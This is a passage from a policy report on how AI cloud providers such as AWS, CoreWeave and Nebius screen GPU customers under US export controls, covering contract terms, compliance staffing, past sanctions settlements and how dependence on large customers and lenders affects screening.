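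AWS and Exoscale also disagree about what the law covers. AWS says on its export compliance page that providing cloud services "is not an export-controlled activity" and cites 2014 advice from BIS. Exoscale tells customers that remote access to controlled GPUs "constitutes an export under U.S. law". AWS had the better reading when both companies wrote these statements, but Exoscale's mistake led it to ask where customers are headquartered almost a year before the November rule made the answer so important. AWS's statement now needs a qualification, because a data center abroad may need a license to turn existing chips over to a restricted customer.

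Warranties give a provider some protection because it can cut off a customer whose warranty is false. Exoscale also requires customers to repay any fines caused by their breach, though this is worth little if the customer is a shell company with no assets. But a warranty does not bind the government. OFAC can penalize a company that did not know its customer was under sanctions, and under the export rules, a provider that ignores obvious warning signs of a violation may be treated as having known about it.

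*Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that operators that only house other companies' GPU servers may also be liable if restricted users reach the machines through a tenant or subtenant. These operators have no contract with those users and usually know only what the tenant tells them about its customers.

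Most providers that mention verification reserve the right to do it but do not commit to doing it. Nebius can ask a customer for documents that confirm its signup details, and can suspend access if they do not arrive within five days. In separate service terms, AWS (2026) can require information to verify compliance, but the clause concerns the customer's content, so it would be an awkward basis for demanding an ownership chart. CoreWeave's trial customers must supply trade compliance documents on request. Exoscale can audit its customers, and it expects them to screen their own users, contractors and beneficial owners and to keep records of the screening.

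E2E is the only provider in these documents that claims to investigate every customer. Its policy "mandates a rigorous process of due diligence for every Signup" but does not describe the process. Crusoe collects "information necessary for Crusoe's compliance obligations" when a customer registers, but does not publish what that includes, so it could be an ownership chart or just a postal address.

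### Self-service accounts and negotiated contracts

The terms in the table apply mainly to customers who sign up online. AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment to open an account, while Nebius requires an email address and an advance payment. Software handles these checks, and a person is likely to look at the account only if something triggers an alert.

Later review is less useful when customers can finish and leave quickly. According to Lambda's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, customers can close their own accounts from the dashboard, so a customer could rent a machine in the evening, finish the job and close the account before staff arrived the next morning.

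Usage limits are the main safeguard on this route. Nebius sets quotas for each customer according to how much it orders and uses, and can change them on request. AWS requires customers who ask for higher limits to give accurate information. Providers have commercial reasons for these limits, such as avoiding unpaid bills and rationing scarce chips, but the limits also keep new accounts well below the BIS threshold. A request for a large increase gives the provider a good opportunity to ask who the customer is. Neither company publishes what its staff consider when deciding on these requests.

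The provider can also learn more from the payment method as the bill grows. Under its 2022 terms, CoreWeave charges monthly invoices below $20,000 to a card and requires a bank transfer for anything larger. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, a customer would reach $20,000 by running 11 GPUs for a month. A transfer shows the name on a bank account, and the bank should have checked the account holder under its own KYC rules. But if the Singapore company pays from its own account in Singapore, the provider learns nothing about Hangzhou from the transfer.

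CoreWeave requires customers to apply even for a free trial, and it can reject any application. Customers it accepts must attend periodic check-ins about how they are using the service. CoreWeave presumably holds these check-ins to win a larger contract, but they also mean that an employee may talk to a trial customer whom a large self-service cloud would handle entirely by software.

A customer who reserves a cluster deals with several more people. A salesperson learns what the customer wants and when. Engineers discuss the size of the job so they can design the network and storage. Lawyers establish which company will sign and whether the signatory has authority. A Crusoe job advertisement, *Senior Legal Counsel, Cloud GTM*, describes a lawyer who will lead negotiations over master service agreements and "bespoke strategic enterprise deals". Any of these people may notice something that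 a signup form would not reveal, such as a customer's engineer who keeps referring questions to colleagues in Hangzhou.

A credit review may reveal more about a customer's ownership than the compliance check does. None of the documents in the table describes a credit review, but a provider that buys equipment for a three-year contract has reason to check whether the customer can pay. The Singapore company would owe about $131 million and has only a dozen employees. A credit analyst would ask for its accounts, find that they could not support the order, and ask for a parent company's guarantee. That guarantee would have to come from the group in Hangzhou, so the provider would learn who the parent was without trying to enforce export rules. A customer that paid in full in advance could avoid the credit review.

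Negotiation can also weaken screening in some respects. A salesperson who earns a commission has a reason to avoid questions that might end the deal, and customers with good lawyers can negotiate limits on the provider's powers. Under its standard terms, CoreWeave has no obligation to assess customer data for information subject to particular legal requirements. In a CoreWeave contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, the wording becomes "no obligation (or right)", so CoreWeave is not permitted to make that assessment.

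Large customers can also protect themselves against rule changes. CoreWeave can change its public acceptable use policy at any time by posting a new version on its website. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, one of its negotiated contracts, applies the version attached to the contract. Another negotiated contract, apparently with Meta, defines the policy as the one on CoreWeave's website and attaches the current version. If CoreWeave added a question about headquarters to its public policy, a customer whose contract applies only the attached version could reasonably say that it never agreed to answer that question.

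A provider therefore tends to know much more about a large customer before signing but may have weaker rights to investigate it afterward. Nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from committed contracts, so its public terms reveal little about how it screens the customers who use most of its chips.

### What a provider can see on bare metal

Bare-metal machines lack a hypervisor, the provider software that runs beneath the customer's operating system on an ordinary cloud server. The hypervisor controls each customer's share of the memory, disks and network, which lets the provider measure what each customer uses and could let it see more than that.

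On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware. The customer chooses the software, holds the passwords and can encrypt the disks. The provider ordinarily cannot log in to see which programs are running or who is using them. AI developers like this because they get the machine's full performance and keep their models and data away from the provider.

The provider can still learn a lot from outside the machine. It owns the power supply and usually the network switches, and a small management computer on each server reports temperatures and faults even when the provider has no access to the operating system. The Singapore company's 2,000 GPUs would fill 250 eight-GPU servers. An H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the whole cluster would draw about 2.5 megawatts at full load and much less when idle. The provider could tell from its electricity meters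 alone that the cluster had been running near full load for six weeks.

Network traffic can help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Servers that train one model together repeatedly exchange large amounts of data to combine their results, while a finished model that fits on one server can answer questions with little traffic between machines. A provider that runs the internal network could often see this difference and use it to question a customer that claimed to be serving product recommendations. The traffic would not show whether the model in training was a shopping recommender or a chatbot, and the exemption depends on that distinction.

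Users' locations are easier to hide. Exoscale forbids customers to use proxies or virtual private networks to get around its country restrictions, and may block connections from restricted countries. Blocking would not catch an engineer in Hangzhou who connected through their company's Singapore office.

A provider can still monitor bare-metal machines fairly closely if the customer accepts it, either by installing monitoring software on them, as CoreWeave does, or by running the system that assigns jobs to them. When a customer insists on running only its own software, the provider may have little more than power and network readings.

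Nebius scans resources that customers have made public, but states in its published terms that it does not screen customer data in advance for compliance with export controls and will instead "materially rely on Customer's notification". CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) gives the company the right, but no obligation, to investigate misuse that it actually knows about.

### Do hyperscalers see more?

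Hyperscalers have a better view than neoclouds of what their small customers do, which is one argument for trusting them more. They rent most small users virtual machines, and many of those users also buy storage, databases and login systems from the same company. The provider can see how these services fit together without opening a file. AWS does not treat the labels that customers give their machines as protected content, so a cluster named after its real owner could reveal who the owner is. A hyperscaler also has millions of other accounts to compare with a suspicious one.

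Hyperscalers have the clearest view of how customers use their services when they run the AI model themselves. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use models from several developers, has automated abuse detection, which can examine the requests customers send to a model. Neoclouds that sell access to finished models can do the same, so this advantage depends on the kind of service rather than the size of the company.

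Hyperscalers' advantage mostly disappears with large GPU clusters. They rent bare-metal machines too, and a customer that encrypts its data on one is as hard to observe as it would be at a neocloud. A neocloud with a few dozen large customers may also know each of them well. Its engineers may have helped design the cluster and may speak to the customer every week. A hyperscaler's engineers do the same for their largest accounts, but a mid-sized customer is more likely to get that attention from a neocloud, where it is an important client.

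Some neoclouds also claim broader rights than AWS to inspect customers' content. In its standard terms, AWS promises not to access or use that content except to provide the service or comply with the law. CoreWeave's standard terms let it "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" when it reasonably believes it needs to, including to enforce the terms or detect fraud. Crusoe can review customers' applications and data when it investigates a possible violation of its use policy. These rights do not help much when disks are encrypted, and large customers may negotiate them away.

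A provider that can see more about its customers does not necessarily turn more of them away. Reuters reviewed public tenders, posts and marketing materials and found that Amazon had offered Chinese organizations access to advanced AI chips and to models such as Anthropic's Claude that they could not otherwise get. Amazon could tell that these customers were Chinese without looking inside their machines, and US law at the time generally allowed it to serve them.

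## Compliance staff, internal controls and past penalties

Contract terms may let a provider demand ownership documents, but someone must read them and decide whether to accept the customer. Some of the most detailed public accounts of this work come from settlements in which Amazon and Microsoft paid US agencies over poor screening. CoreWeave describes its own procedures much more vaguely.

### Who does the screening

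Hyperscalers have far more employees to draw on than CoreWeave, but total headcounts don't show how many of them screen customers. Morningstar's *CoreWeave Inc*, an investor data page, lists 2,189 employees. According to their annual reports, Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025, while at the end of 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 183,000 and Amazon had about 1.56 million, many of them in warehouses.

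OFAC describes compliance staff at Amazon and Microsoft but doesn't say how many there are. Amazon added "significant headcount" to its compliance teams after its violations, according to OFAC (2020). Microsoft set up a team to investigate possible matches with restricted-party lists, and OFAC (2023) reports that the team speaks 16 foreign languages, including Russian, Chinese, Farsi and Arabic. The team supports contractors as well as full-time employees, so a count of Microsoft's own compliance employees would miss some of the people who screen its customers.

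Language skills matter because the team reads company documents and looks into street and email addresses, which software that only compares names cannot do. For the hypothetical Singapore company, a Chinese speaker could read the Hangzhou group's filings and might find the subsidiary in them.

Microsoft's team also passes its findings to a company that sells screening lists, so a neocloud that buys those lists gets some of Microsoft's research. The neocloud still needs someone to judge whether a match is real, and the lists would not help with a parent company that isn't on them, like the Hangzhou group.

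Whether compliance staff can stop a sale matters more than their job titles. The Crusoe lawyer in the advertisement mentioned earlier leads contract negotiations, but that does not mean the lawyer can refuse a customer. According to OFAC, the Microsoft compliance staff who oversee sales are independent of the sales teams and report directly to senior management.

### Three ways to measure a compliance team

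A different provider can rank first on each of three measures of compliance staffing. The numbers in this table are invented and are not estimates for any real company.

| Invented provider | Compliance staff | Customers | GPU contracts | Customers per staff member | Staff per $1 billion of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 400 | 2 million | $200 billion | 5,000 | 2 |
| Large neocloud | 20 | 400 | $100 billion | 20 | 0.2 |
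| Regional provider | 2 | 1,000 | $100 million | 500 | 20 |

The hyperscaler has the largest team, the neocloud has the fewest customers per staff member, and the regional provider has the most staff relative to its contracts. The choice of measure therefore determines which of the three appears to screen best.

The total number of compliance staff matters most for specialist skills, since two people cannot cover 16 languages. The number of staff per customer matters more for ownership searches, which take hours. But this ratio makes hyperscalers look worse than they are, because most of their accounts are too small to justify such a search. A fairer ratio would count only customers whose rentals could contribute meaningfully to the BIS threshold, though a provider would first have to group related accounts.

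Large neoclouds look worst when measured by staff per dollar of contracts. CoreWeave (2026) reported a revenue backlog (contracted revenue it has yet to earn) of $104.2 billion in mid-2026, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts it at about $132.5 billion with the third-quarter results. Even if all 2,189 CoreWeave employees only screened customers, each would be responsible for about $60 million of contracts at the higher figure.

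The amount of screening a contract needs is not proportional to its value. In March 2026, Meta placed an order with CoreWeave worth up to about $21 billion under an existing agreement. CoreWeave did not need a large team to verify Meta's identity. If the same $21 billion had come from 300 little-known companies paying $70 million each, CoreWeave would have had to trace the ownership of all 300.

CoreWeave's compliance spending is also hard to judge, because its income statement has no separate line for it. General and administrative costs, where companies usually record legal staff, fell from $175 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $164 million a year later, while revenue more than doubled. The fall does not show that CoreWeave cut back on compliance, because the company took a large one-off charge in the earlier quarter for employee shares that vested when it went public.

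### CoreWeave's account of its controls

CoreWeave says in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed in May, that it has "implemented certain procedures" to comply with export and sanctions law. It adds that it "cannot ensure that these procedures are fully effective" or that it and outside parties have always complied. CoreWeave does not describe the procedures in this passage or say who carries them out.

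The warning is weak evidence of poor screening. Listed companies have to tell investors about significant risks, and describing a risk broadly helps protect them if shareholders later sue. A company with excellent screening could publish the same warning. It does show that CoreWeave recognizes these laws as a business risk and has some procedures for dealing with them.

CoreWeave is more specific about companies it buys. It says they may lack controls "equivalent to ours" and may keep using their old procedures during a long or incomplete integration. In 2025, for example, CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking the training of AI models. Such a company brings customers it accepted under its own rules. If CoreWeave let them rent GPUs before checking them again, they would not have gone through its usual signup checks.

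CoreWeave also sells through intermediaries and agents, and acknowledges that it could be liable for their violations. An agent may know the customer much better than CoreWeave does, but usually earns a commission and so has an incentive to complete the sale.

In a May 2026 filing, CoreWeave listed the 2024 KYC proposal among the rules it was still monitoring. It did not say there whether it already checked who owned its foreign customers, as the proposal would have required. The filing came six months before the November rule, so it is not evidence of how CoreWeave has responded to that rule.

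CoreWeave's best-known control problems concern its accounts. As of March 31, 2026, it still had "material weaknesses", which are flaws serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that a company will publish materially wrong financial statements without catching the error in time. CoreWeave listed three:

- It lacked effective controls over the computer systems behind its financial reporting.
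- It did not adequately separate financial duties that different people should perform.
- It had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations.

CoreWeave said that the weaknesses had not caused a material misstatement, and that it was hiring staff and adding controls to fix them.

These weaknesses in financial reporting are only indirect evidence about CoreWeave's customer screening. A company with poor accounting records may still investigate its customers carefully, and CoreWeave may use different staff and software for screening than for financial reporting.

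CoreWeave's explanation for its weaknesses is more relevant to customer screening than the weaknesses themselves. The company says it grew rapidly while private and lacked the processes, systems and staff that a public company needs. That growth could have strained customer screening too. Separation of duties also matters in screening, because salespeople should not approve their own customers. These are good reasons to ask CoreWeave how it screens customers, but they do not show that it has accepted anyone it should have refused, or that its controls are worse than those of a private neocloud, which does not have to publish its weaknesses.

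### The Amazon and Microsoft settlements

Amazon settled with OFAC in July 2020, and Microsoft settled with both OFAC and BIS in April 2023.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to OFAC | $134,523 | $2,980,265.86 |
| Paid to BIS | Not part of the case | $624,013, less a credit of $276,382 |
| Conduct in the OFAC case | November 2011 to October 2018 | July 2012 to April 2019 |
| Value of the transactions in the OFAC case | About $269,000 | About $12.1 million |
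| Legal maximum in the OFAC case | About $1.04 billion | About $405 million |
| What the company sold | Mainly low-value retail goods and services | Software licenses and related services |

Amazon's screening software missed some very simple cases. It did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", even though Yalta is in Crimea, which was under a US embargo. It accepted orders for delivery to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred instances, it failed to flag people on OFAC's main sanctions list whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

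Amazon also reported 362 transactions late under a temporary license that let companies wind down business in Crimea if they reported on time. The late-reported transactions lost the license's protection, and OFAC treated them as apparent violations.

Besides hiring staff, Amazon built its own screening lists, improved its blocking of internet addresses in embargoed places and had outside reviewers examine its screening. OFAC describes some of these changes as already made and others as commitments under the settlement. Its account concerns Amazon's retail business and does not mention AWS. The case shows that a company with huge technical resources can run poor screening software for years, but it is not direct evidence of how AWS screened GPU customers then or screens them now.

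Microsoft's mistakes were closer to those a cloud provider might make. The company sold licenses through resellers and did not always learn who the final customer was. Even when it did, its screening software did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. Microsoft was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers after OFAC added names to its sanctions list. The software also missed unlisted companies owned by sanctioned parties, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

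Any of these gaps could let a restricted customer rent GPUs. The ownership gap is the most relevant to the November rule, and Microsoft had that gap even though OFAC's ownership rule was already in force.

Some Microsoft sales staff in Russia deliberately got around the company's customer screening. After OFAC sanctioned the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening led it to reject a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary. The staff then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

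The BIS case involved similar evasion on seven occasions in 2016 and 2017. According to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), employees in Russia ordered licenses for one organization on the Entity List in the names of parties that were not on it. Extra licenses for the other listed organization, a builder of Russian warships, were added under its unlisted affiliates' agreements. A neocloud could make the same mistake if it let an existing customer add GPUs for an affiliate without screening the affiliate.

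Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft to Pay $3.3 Million to Settle Export Controls, Sanctions Violations* (2023) quotes a Microsoft statement that attributed the violations to "screening failures and infractions of a few employees". OFAC's findings suggest that the screening failures were the larger problem. The software could not read Chinese names, a flaw that a few dishonest employees would not explain. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations over seven years, which benefited more than 100 sanctioned parties, and concluded that Microsoft and its subsidiaries had shown "reckless disregard" for US sanctions.

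Microsoft responded by collecting information on customers from their first contact with the company and screening it continuously, not just at each sale. It changed its shutdown procedures so it could disable a sanctioned customer's access. Sales staff became responsible for daily compliance, independent compliance staff began testing their work every quarter, and internal auditors reported to the board. Before Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, service contracts there also needed approval from a "High Risk Deal Desk", which examined the final customer and the structure of the deal.

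OFAC counted these measures in Microsoft's favor when it set the penalty, and BIS made its credit conditional on Microsoft keeping its commitments to OFAC. Continuous screening would help with a customer that changes hands during a three-year GPU contract, if someone updates the ownership data. OFAC does not mention Azure, so it is unclear from its account which of these controls apply to GPU rentals.

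### What penalties show about screening

Past penalties prove that parts of Amazon's and Microsoft's screening were weak at the time, but they do not prove that either company's screening of cloud customers is weak now. The conduct in OFAC's cases ended in 2018 and 2019, and both companies changed their systems afterward. OFAC lists these changes but has not published any later test of them, so evidence that they worked is also limited.

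Both companies also found the violations themselves and reported them. Microsoft reviewed thousands of past transactions and hired more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers to read correspondence. A provider that never reviewed its past sales would be less likely to discover such violations and less likely to be penalized for them. A penalty can therefore indicate both poor screening in the past and a serious effort to find the mistakes later.

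The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how bad the screening was, because it depends partly on the value of the transactions. A shop that sends a sanctioned person a $20 book may have made the same screening error as a cloud that rents that person a thousand GPUs. For both Amazon and Microsoft, OFAC started from half the value of the transactions, because the companies had come forward and it judged the conduct "non-egregious". Amazon paid that amount in full, and Microsoft paid half of it. Amazon's payment was less than 1 percent of the $23.6 million in penalties on OFAC's list for 2020, mainly because the goods were cheap.

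The number of violations is also hard to interpret. The violations in Amazon's settlement were a tiny fraction of the billions of transactions it processes each year, but nearly all of its customers were never restricted. A better measure would be the success rate of restricted customers who tried to buy, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many the software stopped.

The Amazon and Microsoft cases are not a complete list of penalties against cloud companies. A fair comparison would require searching both agencies' records for every provider and its subsidiaries. Even then, finding no penalties against a neocloud would be weak evidence that it screens customers well.

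One reason is that penalties can take years. Amazon settled almost nine years after the earliest transactions in its case, and Microsoft almost eleven. CoreWeave launched its cloud platform only in 2020, so any violations from its early years could still come to light. In its May filing, CoreWeave said it was not a party to any litigation that it expected to harm the business materially. That does not rule out a confidential investigation or a small penalty. A payment the size of Amazon's would not be material to a company that took in about $2.1 billion that quarter.

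The law is a stronger reason. OFAC could have penalized a US neocloud at any time for serving a sanctioned customer. But before the November rule, a neocloud could generally have rented thousands of GPUs to the Singapore company without asking about its parent and still kept a clean record.

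## How dependence on a few large customers affects screening

Many neoclouds have an anchor tenant, a customer so large that the provider's revenue or financing depends on it. Such a customer is worth investigating at length, but if the compliance team finds a problem, the provider may not be able to afford to turn the customer away.

### Concentration in company filings

Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a customer that CoreWeave did not name in its stock-market prospectus accounted for another 15 percent, according to Fortune (2025). In a later article, Fortune (2025) identified the second customer as Nvidia.

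CoreWeave's revenue has since become less concentrated, though two customers still account for more than half of it. In the table below, the figures for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 come from CoreWeave's filing. The shares for the other quarters come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which reproduces what CoreWeave and Nebius reported. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) is the source for Nebius's revenue.

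| Company and period | Revenue | Largest customer | Others at 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2024 | $1.92 billion | 62% (Microsoft) | 15% |
| CoreWeave, January to March 2025 | $982 million | 72% | None |
| CoreWeave, July to September 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% | None |
| CoreWeave, January to March 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% | 20% |
| CoreWeave, April to June 2026 | $2,575 million | 36% | 26% and 10% |
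| CoreWeave, July to September 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% | 24% |
| Nebius, July to September 2026 | $981 million | 33% | Not checked |

CoreWeave discloses a customer's share of revenue only if it is 10 percent or more. Customers below that threshold made up 46 percent of revenue in its latest quarter, and there could have been five of them or hundreds.

The table has no figures for Lambda or Crusoe, but both have very large customers. Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft in November 2025, and Crusoe built a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle uses to serve OpenAI.

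CoreWeave's backlog has also become less concentrated. The company told shareholders that no customer accounted for more than 35 percent of it at the end of 2025, down from 85 percent at the start of the year. OpenAI signed a contract worth nearly $12 billion in March 2025 and added up to $4 billion that May, according to Fortune. Meta signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion in September, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). Anthropic signed a "multibillion-dollar" contract in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

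### Why the letters cannot be matched to names

US accounting rules require a company to disclose the share of revenue from each customer that accounts for 10 percent or more, but not the customer's name. CoreWeave's quarterly tables label these customers A to D, and CoreWeave warns that the letters "may represent different customers than those reported in a previous period". Customer A accounted for 67 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 24 percent a year later, but may not be the same company in both quarters.

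Customer A's share of revenue works out to about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025, then $935 million, $927 million and $879 million in the first three quarters of 2026. One customer on a fixed take-or-pay contract would produce similarly steady amounts, and Microsoft is the obvious candidate. If Customer A was Microsoft throughout, its share fell because CoreWeave's revenue from other customers grew. But one large customer could have replaced another as Customer A without changing the amounts much, and Sean declines to treat Customer A as a single company.

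Some kinds of dependence also don't show up in revenue. At the end of March 2026, Customer C owed 22 percent of CoreWeave's unpaid invoices but had brought in less than 10 percent of that quarter's revenue.

For screening, it matters whether a neocloud's largest customer may rent the GPUs on to others, as Microsoft may, or is more likely to use them itself, as Meta is. The filings omit the customers' names, so an outsider cannot tell which kind the largest customer is.

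### Hyperscalers' revenue and backlog

Hyperscalers depend much less on any one customer for revenue. Microsoft reported that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its roughly $282 billion in revenue in the year to June 2025. CoreWeave's largest customer paid it about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate equal to less than 2 percent of Microsoft's revenue.

The comparison looks very different for backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its roughly $625 billion in contracted commercial revenue, a higher share than any customer had of CoreWeave's backlog at the same date. Amazon and Google have also signed contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it another reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

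A hyperscaler could survive the loss of a large customer more easily than a neocloud could. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon pay for data centers out of the cash their businesses generate, whereas neoclouds have to use outside funding (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If OpenAI left, Microsoft would have too many data centers, but it would still have its income from Windows, Office and the rest of Azure. A neocloud that lost a customer this large could default on its loans.

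### What a large contract pays for

Concentration can help screening because a provider with few customers can get to know each of them well. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $50,000, enough for company records from several countries and a few weeks of a lawyer's time. That is 0.005 percent of a $1 billion contract, but ten times the value of a $5,000 account. Investigating every customer would cost $20 million for a neocloud with 400 customers and $100 billion for a hyperscaler with 2 million accounts.

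These calculations overstate neoclouds' advantage, because whether a provider can afford an investigation depends on the size of the contract, whoever the provider is. A customer that rents 758 H100s, just enough to cross the BIS threshold, would pay about $1.4 million a month at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. The investigation would cost 3.6 percent of one month's rent, or 0.3 percent of a year's. A hyperscaler can therefore afford to investigate any customer that would cross the threshold alone, but not thousands of small accounts that might cross it together. A neocloud that sells only large clusters has few small accounts.

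Large contracts also make it cheap to repeat the investigation. Investigating every year of a five-year, $1 billion contract would cost $250,000, or 0.025 percent of the price, and would give the provider a good chance of noticing if someone bought the customer halfway through.

A long investigation would add little for CoreWeave's best-known customers, though. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all headquartered in the United States, which anyone can quickly confirm. Investigation is most useful when the anchor tenant is obscure, like the hypothetical Singapore company. A regional provider is more likely than CoreWeave to depend on such a customer, and probably has fewer people to investigate it.

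### The power to refuse

Suppose the Singapore company rents its 2,000 H100s from a neocloud in Japan with annual revenue of $130 million. The company pays about $44 million a year, a third of the neocloud's revenue. In the fourteenth month, the neocloud's staff hear a rumor that the Hangzhou group has bought the company. If they ask and the rumor is true, the neocloud will need a license to keep serving the company. Without one, it will lose the last 22 months of the contract, worth about $80 million, and perhaps miss payments on the loan that bought the GPUs. AWS would lose the same amount on the same contract, but $44 million a year is less than 0.05 percent of its revenue.

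The neocloud's managers therefore have a strong reason not to ask questions about a large customer. Export law gives them reasons to ask anyway, since deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them, and a provider that ignores the rule may find it hard to get more chips. These threats are more effective when a violation is plain than when there is only a rumor and someone can suggest looking into it after the next loan payment.

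A cloud provider faces the most pressure to accept a restricted customer when that customer is its main one, as ByteDance reportedly is for the much smaller cloud Aolani. Refusing such a customer could put the provider out of business.

Debt makes losing even an ordinary anchor tenant more expensive. Global Data Center Hub puts CoreWeave's interest bill for the third quarter of 2026 at $846 million, or 23 percent of revenue. Without its largest customer, the same bill would have been 33 percent of the remaining revenue.

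Customers are also becoming a source of finance. They advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion that quarter, more than its operations generated in cash, and CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments. According to Webull, Nebius expects more than $9 billion in 2026, nearly three times the revenue it forecast for the year. A provider usually spends such money on chips and buildings well before it delivers the service. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion in deferred revenue (service billed but not yet delivered) and $3.3 billion in cash, including cash it could use only for specific purposes. If a dispute with a large customer led to a refund, CoreWeave might have to borrow to pay it.

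IREN, a bitcoin miner turned neocloud, has taken on a similar risk. TechInformed describes a five-year, $9.7 billion contract under which Microsoft prepays 20 percent of each stage, or about $1.9 billion in all. IREN in turn agreed to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and other equipment from Dell and unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's side of the purchase, so it would still owe Dell if it suspended Microsoft.

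Some anchor tenants also own shares in the provider. In March 2025, CoreWeave issued $350 million of stock to a "strategic customer" as part of a commercial agreement. The customer was almost certainly OpenAI, since Fortune reports that OpenAI's contract came with a stake in CoreWeave. The shares were about 2 percent of the company, so the contract gives OpenAI far more influence than its votes do.

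A chip shortage restores some of a provider's power to refuse a customer. If other buyers are waiting, the neocloud in the example could suspend the Singapore company and lose $3.6 million from a month of idle GPUs instead of $80 million. CoreWeave had little near-term capacity left to sell in August 2026, and Nvidia had agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. That agreement runs until 2032 and had an initial value of $6.3 billion, which is less than six quarters of payments from CoreWeave's largest customer.

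A shortage can end, however, before the provider has repaid its debts. The provider would also find it much harder to replace the tenant of an entire campus than a customer renting 2,000 GPUs, particularly if it designed the campus around that tenant's needs. Dependence on a few large customers is therefore most likely to weaken screening after signing, when the provider has already borrowed against the contract and spent the money.

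### Lenders as a check

Lenders have a reason to investigate a neocloud's large customers, because those customers' payments will repay the loans. Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave* describes a cycle in which a neocloud sells capacity to a larger cloud, borrows against the contract and buys more chips. Some loans depend on a particular customer. For example, a CoreWeave credit agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha defines the "Master Services Agreement" as CoreWeave's contract of March 7, 2025, with OpenAI.

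A bank making such a loan will want to know whether the customer can pay and whether anything could stop it from paying. Since November 2026, a missing export license could stop it. A bank financing the Japanese neocloud would therefore have a commercial reason to ask who ultimately owns the Singapore company. The bank's lawyers could make the ownership documents a condition of the loan, and the neocloud could cite that condition to make it less awkward to ask its customer for them.

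Lenders are a less reliable check once they have paid out the money. A lender that discovers a problem with a customer in the second year wants the customer to keep paying as much as the neocloud does. It can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the law, but that could bankrupt the borrower and leave the lender with used GPUs. The best time for a lender to insist on answers is before it pays out the money, and a delayed-draw loan, which the borrower takes in stages, gives it several chances to do so.

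The type of debt also affects how closely lenders examine customer contracts. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* announced a $3.1 billion delayed-draw loan that banks had syndicated, or divided among many lenders. A lender with a small part of such a loan will probably rely on the lead bank's research. CoreWeave also raised more than $10 billion through unsecured debt and convertible bonds. Investors in this debt depend on the whole company's finances, so they have less reason to study any one contract.

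If an anchor tenant pays for the GPUs in advance, the neocloud may not need a bank loan, in which case no lender will check who the tenant is.

### Nvidia as a check

In March 2025, Nvidia was CoreWeave's main chip supplier and one of its largest customers, and it owned 6 percent of CoreWeave's stock, according to Fortune. It bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026. Nvidia's role as supplier matters most for screening because a neocloud needs new chips to grow.

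Section 744.24 also gives chip suppliers a legal reason to ask about a neocloud's customers, but the supplier is often a server maker rather than Nvidia. IREN, for example, is buying its GPUs from Dell, so Dell would have to ask first.

A supplier knows less about the neocloud's customers than the neocloud does. It can ask for a list of expected customers before shipping, but it has no contract with them and cannot see their usage afterward. If the neocloud knows the Singapore company only by its registered name, the supplier will get only that name.

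Nvidia's commercial interests in screening are mixed. It earns the same from a GPU wherever the eventual user is, and it has publicly opposed many US limits on sales to China. But it could lose far more from a violation that led BIS to tighten its licenses than it would earn from one neocloud's order. Nvidia is also a shareholder in CoreWeave and one of its customers, so it wants CoreWeave to keep growing. It is therefore likely to screen as much as the law requires, and there is little reason to expect more.

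### When the anchor tenant is a cloud

Microsoft rents GPUs from several neoclouds. Nebius (2025) announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft in September 2025. In the announcement of Microsoft's contract with IREN two months later, a Microsoft executive said the capacity was "for our customers". Dataconomy (2025) reports that Microsoft also agreed to take about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs from Nscale, a British neocloud, at three data centers in Europe and one in the United States.

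Not all of this capacity goes to Azure customers. Weinberg and Gardizy reported that Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion at CoreWeave between 2023 and the end of the decade to run AI models, which could include models for its own products. But when Microsoft rents the GPUs to others, it is responsible for screening the final users.

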